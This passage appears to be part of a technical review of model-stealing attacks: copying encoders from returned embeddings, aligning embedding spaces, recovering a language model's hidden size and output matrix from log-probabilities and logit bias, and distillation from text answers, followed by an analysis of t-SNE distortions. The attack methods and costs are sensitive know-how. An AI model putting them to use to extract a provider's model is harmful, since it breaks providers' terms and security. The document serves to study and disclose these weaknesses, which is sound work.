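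Suppose the target gives two pictures the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). One surrogate returns (10, 0) for both. Its squared distance from the target is only 1 for each picture, but its outputs don't distinguish the pictures. A second surrogate returns (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5). Its squared distance is 25.25 for each picture, but doubling its output would give a perfect copy. At a temperature of 0.01, InfoNCE gives the second surrogate a loss of 0.13 and the first a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing between the two pictures.

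A contrastive loss also uses each response more often. With squared error, each embedding is used once per pass, as the right answer for its own picture. With a contrastive loss and a batch of 128, it also serves as a wrong answer for the other 127 pictures. This changes which errors the training corrects first, which matters when the surrogate can't match every embedding exactly. It doesn't extract any more information from the target, since a surrogate that matched every embedding exactly would also reproduce the relations between them.

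Dziedzic and colleagues compared the losses on a CIFAR-10 encoder, using pictures of house numbers from a set called SVHN as queries. These are the surrogates' accuracies on CIFAR-10, where the target reached 79.0%:

| Queries | Squared error | Soft nearest neighbour | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 40.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 60.4% | 59.3% |
| 50,000 | 61.6% | 70.9% | 71.8% |

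Squared error worked best with very few queries but levelled off at around 60%, while the contrastive losses kept improving for longer. An adversary could get within about seven points of the target even without querying it with images of animals or vehicles, the classes in CIFAR-10.

### How good the 2022 copies were

The best-known result used more suitable pictures. With 9,000 queries and the soft nearest neighbour loss, the surrogate reached 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.0% for the target, which had trained on 50,000 pictures. However, the queries came from the CIFAR-10 test set, so the surrogate had probably trained on most of the pictures used to measure its accuracy, though without their labels. STL10, a separate collection of photographs, gives a fairer comparison, and the surrogate was still close there, with 67.1% against the target's 67.9%.

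Dziedzic and colleagues then compared copying an encoder from its embeddings with copying a classifier built on the same kind of encoder. For the classifier copy, they removed the final layer and trained a new one for each task:

| Test | Target encoder | Copied from embeddings | Copied from classifier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 75.5% | 66.9% |
| STL10 | 67.9% | 64.6% | 56.0% |
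| SVHN | 65.1% | 69.6% | 38.1% |

The pattern fits the counting argument. A ten-class head passes on at most nine directions of a 512-number embedding, the ones that separate CIFAR-10's classes. STL10 has nearly the same classes, and the classifier copy was 8.6 points behind on both datasets. It was 31.5 points behind on house numbers, which the head was not trained to tell apart.

The comparison doesn't show which classifier output was responsible. Dziedzic and colleagues call the stolen outputs labels in their text, but their results heading groups labels, posteriors and logits together. A gap between embeddings and labels would be much less surprising than the same gap between embeddings and logits.

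Larger encoders were harder to copy. The target in the next test had trained on 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet and returned 2,048 numbers per picture. The adversary queried it with ImageNet training pictures and used InfoNCE:

| Test | Target | Copy, 50,000 queries | Copy, 250,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| STL10 | 94.9% | 64.9% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.33% | 65.2% | 80.0% |
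| SVHN | 79.39% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.45% | 35.1% | 57.0% |

The copy nearly matched the target at sorting clothes into ten types, but fell 14 points short on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. An easy test can therefore overstate how good a copy is. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was still rising at 250,000 queries, so the gap may be due more to the query budget than to any limit of the method. After 200,000 queries, a copy trained with squared error reached 22.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.4% for one trained with InfoNCE.

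The encoder in that test was a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters. The largest text encoder in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) has 10 billion, so the query counts from 2022 are a poor guide to how many queries it would take to copy a current model.

### Fewer queries, unfamiliar pictures and altered vectors

An adversary with few pictures can stretch them by flipping or recolouring them, but sending every altered version to the target is expensive. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, avoided the extra queries. An encoder trained to give similar embeddings to altered versions of a picture will return almost the same vector for each of them, so the adversary can query the original once and reuse its vector. If *t*(*x*) is the stored response, *s* is the surrogate and *a*(*x*) is an altered picture, the surrogate minimises the average of

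$$\lVert t(x) - s(x)\rVert + \lambda\,\lVert t(x) - s(a(x))\rVert$$

where λ sets the weight of the altered pictures. With 2,500 pictures and 100 rounds of training, this takes 2,500 queries instead of 252,500. The shortcut depends on how the target was trained. It would teach the wrong lesson if the target's embeddings were meant to distinguish colours, say, and the adversary altered colours.

Liu and colleagues used those 2,500 ImageNet pictures to copy a CIFAR-10 encoder. The copy reached 79.4% on traffic signs, against the target's 80.7%, and 77.0% on house numbers, against the target's 59.6%. They suspect the copy did better on house numbers because those pictures look more like ImageNet than like the target's training pictures. They had also given the copy a deeper network than the target's. Whatever explains the 17-point gap, some of the copy's ability on house numbers came from something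 other than the target.

They also attacked encoders built by companies. OpenAI trained CLIP, its encoder for pictures and text, on 400 million picture-text pairs, using 592 graphics processors for 432 hours. Copying its image encoder took 113,000 pictures and 53.9 hours on one processor, and the copy kept at least 93% of CLIP's accuracy on each of four fairly simple tasks. Copying a paid encoder from Clarifai cost $16, while using Clarifai's service to train and test classifiers for the four tasks cost $931.60.

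*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the loss function. Its attack, Cont-Steal, extends InfoNCE by also pushing apart the surrogate's own embeddings of different pictures. This helped most when the adversary's pictures were unlike the target's training pictures. For a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, Cont-Steal achieved 5.5 points higher fidelity than squared error with CIFAR-10 queries, and about 21 points higher with STL10 queries. Later attacks on GNNs adopted its contrastive approach.

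Sha and colleagues also separated the responses that Dziedzic and colleagues had grouped. Using STL10 pictures and no contrastive loss, they copied a CIFAR-10 classifier from its posteriors with 35.9% accuracy, and the encoder from its embeddings with 50.0%. Embeddings therefore had an advantage over full posteriors even without a contrastive loss. Their advantage over labels grew as the queries became less suitable. When the adversary had the target's own training pictures, fidelity was 78.5% from embeddings and 71.2% from labels. With pictures of house numbers, it was 50.7% and 19.2%, where guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. When a picture belongs to none of the classes, the adversary learns very little from its label but can still learn from its embedding how the encoder represents shapes and colours.

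These attacks assume that the provider returns the embedding unaltered. If the provider adds noise or rounds the numbers, the surrogate learns from corrupted targets. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added two steps before the surrogate's training. First, the adversary builds its own encoders, alters their outputs in known ways, and trains classifiers to recognise which kind of alteration the provider is using. Second, a network trained on the same examples estimates the original vectors from the altered ones. This raised the accuracy of existing attacks by up to 24.63%.

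### Commercial text encoders

Text encoders are a more tempting target because companies sell access to them by the million words. In 2023, Dziedzic and other colleagues copied sentence encoders, but they assumed that the adversary knew the target's architecture and training data. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) made neither assumption and attacked two flagship models then on sale, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0.

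They collected embeddings for about 8.7 million search queries and web passages from MSMARCO, a public data set. The surrogate was BERT, a public language model from 2018, in versions with 110 and 340 million parameters. The larger BERT produces 1,024 numbers per text and OpenAI's model produces 3,072, so the surrogate needed a final linear layer to convert its output to the larger size. The training loss was the negative cosine similarity between the surrogate's embedding and OpenAI's.

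Retrieval tests rank documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding, so they test the copy's geometry directly, without a new head. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The surrogate is the larger BERT.

| | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, original | 71.7 | 71.1 |
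| Web search, copy | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| Other subjects, original | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| Other subjects, copy | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| Other subjects, copy encodes only the queries | 47.4 | 51.9 |
| Embeddings bought | $88 | $68 |
| Computing | $198 | $198 |

On web search, which the training data covered, the copies were about as good as the originals. On the other tests, which included medicine, finance and fact-checking, they scored five to six points lower than the originals. The last retrieval row is for an adversary who already has documents encoded by the original and uses the copy only to encode new queries. For Cohere's model, this setup recovered nearly all the loss, which is possible only because the copy had learned the original's coordinates.

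Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. A surrogate trained on 100,000 of Cohere's embeddings scored 67.5 on web search, while one trained on 400,000 of OpenAI's scored 64.9. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model, like the surrogate, started from BERT, because its published tokenizer, which splits text into units, is BERT's. If so, the adversary had guessed part of the target before sending a query. But OpenAI's vectors are three times as long, which could also explain the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Tamber and colleagues mention that another group trained the smaller version of BERT to a retrieval score comparable with both commercial models, so copying was a cheap way to get a good encoder but not the only one.

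The contrastive loss from Cont-Steal did worse here than a plain cosine loss. In tests with 100,000 samples from Cohere's model, surrogates scored 52.1 on average with the cosine loss, and 47.1 and 21.2 with the contrastive loss at two temperatures. Better tuning might narrow the gap, but a more basic reason for it may be that a batch often contains several texts on the same subject, which the target model places close together and the contrastive loss pushes apart. A linear head trained afterwards could correct some of that distortion, but retrieval uses the angles between embeddings as they are.

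Companies that compress their own encoders have also found that simple matching works. *NanoVDR* (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter text encoder to reproduce the query embeddings of a 2-billion-parameter model, using only the cosine between the two models' embeddings. In *HARNESS-LM* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter query encoder recovered the retrieval quality of a 4-billion-parameter one by minimising the distance between their embeddings, while the larger model continued to encode the documents. *LEAF* (2025) also trains small encoders directly in the larger model's space. *Giga-Embeddings* instead matches the pattern of similarities between a query and a set of candidate texts, so the two models' embeddings can differ in length.

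An adversary who buys embeddings could also use these losses, since none of them requires access to the larger model's weights. The results still somewhat overstate how well theft would work, because both encoders in the *HARNESS-LM* test came from the same family, Qwen3-Embedding, and an adversary would usually know much less about the target's origins.

Many search services return only documents, not embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed that even an unordered set of documents can reveal which of several known encoders a service uses. The adversary runs each candidate on the same public documents, sends the service unusual queries such as random strings, and rules out every candidate that retrieves a different set from the service. This doesn't copy an unknown encoder, but if the identified encoder has public weights, the adversary can download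 it instead of copying it.

### Aligning two spaces without pairs

All these attacks train on pairs of an input and the target's embedding of it. Someone with only a leaked database of embeddings, and neither the texts nor access to the encoder, would have no such pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could still relate the leaked vectors to those of a public encoder. They conjectured that encoders trained for the same purpose on the same kind of data arrive at much the same geometry, and that the arrangement of the points alone is therefore enough to align two embedding spaces.

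The vec2vec method trains networks to translate vectors between two embedding spaces in both directions. The translations have to look like genuine vectors from the other space, return to their starting points when translated back, and preserve the similarities between points. In one test, dropping the similarity requirement cut the rate of correct matches from 91% to zero.

Training used two sets of a million embeddings from different texts. A translated vector counted as a match if it was closer to the right text's embedding than to those of 8,191 other texts. Three of the encoders were built on BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs show little about how well translation works. For pairs built on different base models, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, but translated ones matched the right text 82% to 100% of the time. Their average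 cosine similarity to the correct vector was between 0.74 and 0.87.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found that a nearly rigid rotation is enough to align two encoders' embeddings. The method groups each set of embeddings into clusters, then matches clusters across the sets by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own set. It then fits a rotation to the matched points and refines it repeatedly. The method equalled or exceeded vec2vec's alignment with 60,000 samples instead of two million, on an ordinary processor. Two separately trained encoders can therefore already be rough copies of each other, up to a linear map that preserves angles.

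With this method, an adversary can approximate an encoder they have never queried by encoding any text with a public model and translating the result into the hidden model's space. The approximation is much coarser than a trained surrogate. A cosine of 0.8 is enough to pick one text out of thousands of unrelated ones, but it may be too low to rank passages that are nearly equally relevant, as a search engine often must. The method also recovers only what the two models have in common, and the hidden model's owner may be charging for the part that public models lack.

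Alignment was much less reliable on text unlike the training data. On medical records, vec2vec found the right record between 1% and 60% of the time for pairs of encoders built on different base models. Translations to and from CLIP, which was also trained on images, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, reports that unpaired alignment between speech and text also performs worse than paired alignment. The amount of leaked data matters too. In one of Jha and colleagues' tests, 50,000 embeddings from the hidden model gave 81% correct matches, but 10,000 gave only 1%. An adversary who can query the target gets paired embeddings with every response, and can fit the same kind of map by ordinary regression.

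## Next-token probabilities: when a posterior is wider than the embedding

A language model is a classifier with unusually many classes. Its input is text, and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

The three-class posterior in the previous section revealed only two of an embedding's 256 directions. A posterior over 32,000 tokens is wide enough to reveal every direction of an 8,192-number embedding, and its log-probabilities vary in only about 8,192 of the 32,000 possible directions. By counting those directions across many posteriors, an adversary can learn how many numbers the embedding has, and from the directions themselves they can recover the head up to a linear map.

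### Many scores from few numbers

The head of a language model is usually a linear layer with no added constant, *z* = *Wh*, where *h* is the embedding and *z* is the vector of logits. If the model has *v* tokens and a hidden size of *d*, *W* is a tall *v* × *d* matrix with one row per token. Each vector of logits is a sum of the *d* columns of *W*, weighted by the numbers in *h*, so the logits stay within a subspace of at most *d* dimensions whatever text the adversary sends.

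Take a model with five tokens and a two-number embedding. The table shows its logits for three prompts, whose embeddings are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1):

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (−2, 0) | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| E | (0, −2) | −2 | −6 | 2 |

The third response is twice the first minus the second. Any further response would also be a combination of the first two, since every two-number embedding is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The responses therefore all lie in one plane, even though each contains five numbers.

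Interfaces usually return log-probabilities ("logprobs") instead of logits. For each prompt, the two differ by an amount that is the same for every token, and subtracting the average log-probability removes it. For prompt 1, the log-probabilities are −1.41, −2.41, −0.41, −7.41 and −5.41. Their average is −3.41, and subtracting it gives the original logits, 2, 1, 3, −4 and −2. The recovery is exact because these logits average zero; in general, the adversary gets the logits minus their average. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that those vectors also span at most *d* dimensions.

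To count the dimensions, the adversary stacks many responses into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how far the responses spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The three responses in the table have singular values of about 10.2, 7.1 and 0, so the hidden size is two. The count can be too low only if the embeddings or the columns of *W* don't span all *d* dimensions. Rounding errors in real responses make the surplus singular values tiny instead of zero, so the adversary looks for a sudden drop in the singular values.

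The adversary needs more than *d* responses to see the drop. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048. Each of the first 2,048 responses added another sizeable singular value, and further responses added none.

The same responses also give the head. In the example, the first two responses side by side form a matrix with rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4), (−4, −2) and (−2, −6). This is *WG*, where *G* is an invertible matrix that the adversary doesn't know. It works as well as the original, because

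$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h).$$

For prompt 3, the adversary's embedding is (2, −1) and the true one is (3, −1), but both give the same logits. Carlini and colleagues also prove that an adversary can never fully determine *W* from responses if the model is a transformer with residual connections, which is the standard design.

As the previous section explained, an invertible linear map does little harm to a copied embedding. An adversary with complete posteriors from a language model therefore learns every prompt's embedding in a usable form, along with the matching head. An adversary with only embeddings still has to find a head. A language model's full posterior can thus disclose more than the embedding behind it, which reverses the usual ranking.

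### What the attacks recovered

Two groups published this result in March 2024. Carlini and colleagues first tested it on six open models, where they could check the answers. For five of the models, their estimate of the hidden size was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions. After they fitted the best linear map from the recovered output matrices to the true ones, the typical error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 per weight, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix.

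They then attacked five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. No production service they knew of returned complete logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, a feature known as logit bias, and the two features together exposed the rest of the vector. The costs were:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the output matrix |
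|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the group to keep two of them secret. The paper states in one sentence that the matrix attack succeeded on all five models, but according to its table of results, the group ran that attack only on ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights.

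Finlayson and colleagues published a guess of 4,096 for the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 posteriors for under $1,000 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They chose the lower figure because designers tend to use powers of two and because corrupted responses would inflate the count. About 500 bad responses out of 6,000 would account for the difference. The measurement alone supports only an upper limit of about 4,650, and designers don't always use powers of two. OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536.

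From the hidden size of 4,096, they inferred that the model probably had about seven billion active parameters, like other models with that hidden size. They added that the total could be much higher if the model used only part of its network for each token.

### What they did not recover

Neither group recovered more than the last layer and its width. If gpt-3.5-turbo had a hidden size of 4,096 and seven billion parameters, its output matrix would hold about 410 million of those parameters, or 6%. The other 94%, the encoder that turns text into embeddings, would remain unknown, and the output matrix can't generate text without it.

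The method can't recover the layers before the last step, because it relies on that step being linear and the earlier layers are not. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues answer "Probably not" to the question of whether the attack could extend to a whole model. The cryptanalytic attacks on small ReLU networks, described earlier, don't recover the remaining layers either. They need inputs that the adversary can change by tiny amounts, whereas text changes one whole token at a time, and they can't handle the attention layers that language models use.

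The final layer is more useful to an adversary who already has the rest of the model. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Zanella-Béguelin and others on models that combined a public encoder with a private final layer, where recovering that layer completes the copy. For a model whose encoder is also private, Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering the final layer.

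*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) considers the theft of entire models, but only in theory. Its "low-rank" models generalise hidden Markov models, a much older and simpler kind of language model that Claude Shannon worked with in 1951. A tall final matrix is not enough for the results to apply to a transformer.

### Identifying a model by its geometry

Two separately trained models almost never have the same subspace, so a complete posterior can reveal which model produced it. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated this using the released training snapshots of Pythia-70M. A posterior from one snapshot fitted that snapshot's subspace, but not those of the snapshots just before and after it.

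A customer could use this to check on a provider. If the logits for a prompt change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If both change, that suggests the provider has retrained the head. The test could also expose a company secretly reselling an open model against its licence, although slight retraining would avoid detection. For these reasons, Finlayson and colleagues recommended that providers consider keeping the access that made the measurement possible.

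However, anyone who has worked out the subspace can easily forge new vectors that lie in it, so *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) uses a second constraint. Nearly all current language models rescale the embedding to a fixed length shortly before the head. This puts the possible embeddings on a sphere, which the linear steps that follow stretch into a high-dimensional ellipse.

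Suppose the five-token model gave every embedding a length of 5. It could then produce the embedding (3, 4), whose logits are (3, 4, 7, −6, −8). The logits (3, 3, 6, −6, −6) lie in the same plane, but the model could not produce them, because their embedding, (3, 3), has a length of about 4.2.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They first shifted each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, so that the older test could no longer tell them apart. The true source's outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipse than any other model's were. The ellipse test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the snapshot before it.

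An adversary would apparently have to find the ellipse before forging an output. The general equation for such a surface has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, which is 5 for the toy model and 8,394,752 for a hidden size of 4,096. The adversary needs about one response per coefficient. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, enough responses would have cost about $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

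Computing the ellipse is harder still, because the time required grows with the sixth power of the hidden size. Finlayson and colleagues computed it for a model with a hidden size of 64. Extrapolating from test runs at sizes up to 256, they estimated that it would take four years for babbage-002 and about 16,000 years for a model with 70 billion parameters. They cautioned that these estimates only give an intuition, and nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

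The difficulty also limits how much of the head an adversary can steal. Carlini and colleagues show that the ellipse would in principle narrow the unknown matrix *G* to a rotation or reflection, but they had no efficient way to do this. With a hidden size of 4,096, the narrowing would cut the number of unknown values from about 16.8 million to 8.4 million.

This kind of signature wouldn't expose a surrogate trained on the target's answers. The surrogate has its own head, and therefore its own ellipse.

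### Who returns token probabilities now

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited how customers could combine logit bias with log-probabilities in one query, which made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered logit bias.

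Since then, the leading providers have mostly stopped returning token probabilities from their strongest models, though OpenAI still returns them for some. OpenAI's API reference lists log-probabilities as an optional output, but according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove them from any request that uses the model's reasoning mode. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so they don't return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without it.

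Anthropic returns no next-token probabilities through the compatibility layer that lets customers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log-probabilities and logit bias as "ignored", and the log-probability field in responses as "always empty".

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Gemini models on Google's cloud platform would return log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. The October 2025 version of *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* overlooks this and describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider giving access to log-probabilities. Developers later found that the feature had stopped working for Gemini 3 and 3.1, and one of them posted the error message in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. J_Kvt asked whether this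 was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and a reply on Google's developer forum said that the change was intentional and applied to all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, and this one doesn't cover Gemini 4.

When a provider returns a short list of scores, the list can still reveal more than the next word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tests probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict features of the input that the query didn't ask about. The probes did better than chance when given only the 20 highest logits and as few as 100 training examples. They recover information about the input, so they don't give an adversary any of the model's weights.

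### When only text comes back

A text answer is a series of labels, one for each token. Unlike an image classifier's label, each is usually drawn at random from the posterior, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An adversary could repeat a prompt to estimate the probabilities of the most likely tokens. But a token with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear, and the geometric attacks need precise scores for thousands of tokens. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering complete posteriors from an interface without logit bias.

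The adversary can still train a surrogate on the answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*<sub>n</sub>, the surrogate's training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where *q* is the probability that the surrogate gives to the target's next token. This is the hard-label training described earlier, repeated at every position, so an answer of 500 tokens supplies 500 training examples. The adversary normally starts from a model that already knows the language and uses the answers to teach it how the target solves problems or follows instructions. The result is a thief's copy, judged by how well it performs, and its weights need not resemble the target's at all.

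Providers also choose which text to return. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps would be valuable for training a surrogate. According to its reference, OpenAI's API can return them in encrypted form, while Anthropic's main interface can return a summary. An adversary who receives only the final answer has to find another way to teach the surrogate how to reach it.

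Opinions have shifted on how well this kind of copying works. In their 2024 blog post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that stealing or distilling a model generally wouldn't be more cost-effective than training one from scratch. The 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues cites research that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5's with minimal resources. Similar performance is a looser standard than fidelity, and it doesn't show how much of the surrogate's ability came from the answers and how much it already had.

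In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a competing model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competitors.

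## What a t-SNE projection keeps and what it discards

An adversary can collect embeddings, posteriors or labels one query at a time because each describes a single input. t-SNE instead positions all the points in a batch jointly, using only the distances between their embeddings, so each point's position depends on the others.

### From distances to neighbours

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the algorithm. Its first half turns the distances between embeddings into probabilities of being neighbours. For embeddings *h*₁ to *h*<sub>n</sub>, it computes

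$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

This is the chance of picking *j* as a neighbour of *i* if the choice favours closer embeddings according to a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on *i* with width σ<sub>i</sub>. For each *i*, the probabilities sum to one, however far away the other embeddings are.

The user sets the widths indirectly, through the perplexity. This is 2 raised to the entropy of a point's probabilities in bits, and it works as a smooth count of neighbours. For example, a point whose probability is spread evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The algorithm adjusts each σ<sub>i</sub> until every point has the chosen perplexity, typically between 5 and 50. Embeddings in sparse regions get wider curves than those in dense regions, so this step already removes much of the difference between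 a loose group and a tight one. It also removes the overall scale, because doubling every distance just doubles every width.

The two directions of each pair can give different probabilities, so the algorithm combines them:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Together these numbers form the table *P*, which is all that the second half of the algorithm uses.

Take four embeddings in two pairs, A with B and C with D. The squared distance is 1 within a pair and 9 across pairs, and 2σ² is 1 for every point. Seen from A, the weight of B is *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.3679, and the weights of C and D are *e*<sup>−9</sup>, or 0.0001234 each. The probability that B is A's neighbour is therefore

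$$p_{B|A} = \frac{0.3679}{0.3679 + 2\times 0.0001234} \approx 0.9993$$

Now add 91 to every squared distance, making them 92 and 100. The distances themselves are 9.59 and 10, so the four embeddings are almost equally far apart. But every weight has shrunk by the same factor, *e*<sup>−91</sup>, which cancels:

$$p_{B|A} = \frac{e^{-91}e^{-1}}{e^{-91}\left(e^{-1}+2e^{-9}\right)} \approx 0.9993$$

The perplexity is also unchanged, so the algorithm computes the same widths. *P* is therefore identical for the two sets of embeddings, and any plot fits both equally well.

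### From neighbours to a plot

The second half of the algorithm looks for positions *y*₁ to *y*<sub>n</sub> on the plane that reproduce *P*. It measures closeness on the plot by

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

The "t" in t-SNE comes from the Student *t*-distribution, the curve it uses for distances on the plot. This curve has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian, meaning it falls off more slowly with distance. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances between points in many dimensions. For example, eleven points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. If t-SNE used a Gaussian on the plot as well as in the original space, many weak attractions between moderately distant points would pull the groups together.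 The heavy tail lets the algorithm put those points much further apart.

The algorithm starts from small random positions and moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *P* and *Q*:

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

At each step, a pair moves closer together if *p*<sub>ij</sub> exceeds *q*<sub>ij</sub>, and further apart if it doesn't. The process usually ends in a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement improves, so different starting positions can produce different plots.

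In the example, the closeness within a pair in *P* is *e*<sup>8</sup>, or about 2,981, times the closeness across pairs. The plot can match this ratio exactly by putting A on top of B and C on top of D, with 54.6 units between the two dots, since 1 + 54.6² is about 2,982. The loss is then zero, so the plot has no error by t-SNE's own measure. A Gaussian on the plot would have needed a gap of only 2.8 units.

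The divergence penalises separating neighbours much more than putting unrelated points together. A pair with *p* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.01, which are neighbours that the plot has separated, adds 0.80 to the divergence. A pair with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.25, which are non-neighbours that the plot has put together, adds −0.03 and raises the total only by leaving less probability for other pairs. Close neighbours among the embeddings therefore tend to stay close on the plot, but two points that are close on the plot may not have been neighbours.

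### One plot from many data sets

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used the cancellation to show how little a plot reveals about the strength of clusters. They measured strength with the silhouette score. For each point, it takes the average distance to the nearest other cluster, subtracts the average distance within the point's own cluster, and divides by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means well-separated clusters and a score near 0 means almost none. For the four points:

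| | Distance within a pair | Distance across pairs | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| After adding 91 | 9.59 | 10 | 0.04 |
| The plot of either | 0 | 54.6 | 1 |

Bergam and colleagues proved that any clustered data set can be altered to reduce its silhouette score to any fraction of the original, however small, without changing any of the plots that t-SNE can converge to. They built such an altered version of a real data set of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers, and its plot was hard to tell from the original's. The alteration preserved the order of the distances between cells, so each cell kept the same nearest neighbour.

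Independent noise spread over hundreds of dimensions adds roughly the same constant to every squared distance, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring it may be useful. If someone first reduces the data with another method, as practitioners often do before running t-SNE, the cancellation is no longer exact. In their tests, however, Bergam and colleagues still got similar plots from data sets with very different cluster strengths.

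Nearly identical data sets can also give very different plots. Suppose all six squared distances among the four points are 10,000. Every pair then has the same *p*, and every pair on the plane can have the same *q* only if all four points are on one spot. If the squared distances from A to B and from C to D fall to 9,992, a change of 0.08%, the differences between squared distances are the same as in the first example, so the best plot has two dots 54.6 units apart. Bergam and colleagues proved that any two plots t-SNE can produce for the same number of points could come from two arbitrarily similar data sets. With 200 nearly equidistant points, changes of 1% or less gave them strikingly different plots.

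Adding a single point to a dataset can remove the clusters from its t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions the points are nearly equidistant, and if many points lie one unit apart, their average is only about 0.7 from each. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the points and received much of their neighbour probability. In a test with embeddings of 2,225 news articles, it took 220 added points to halve the plot's silhouette score.

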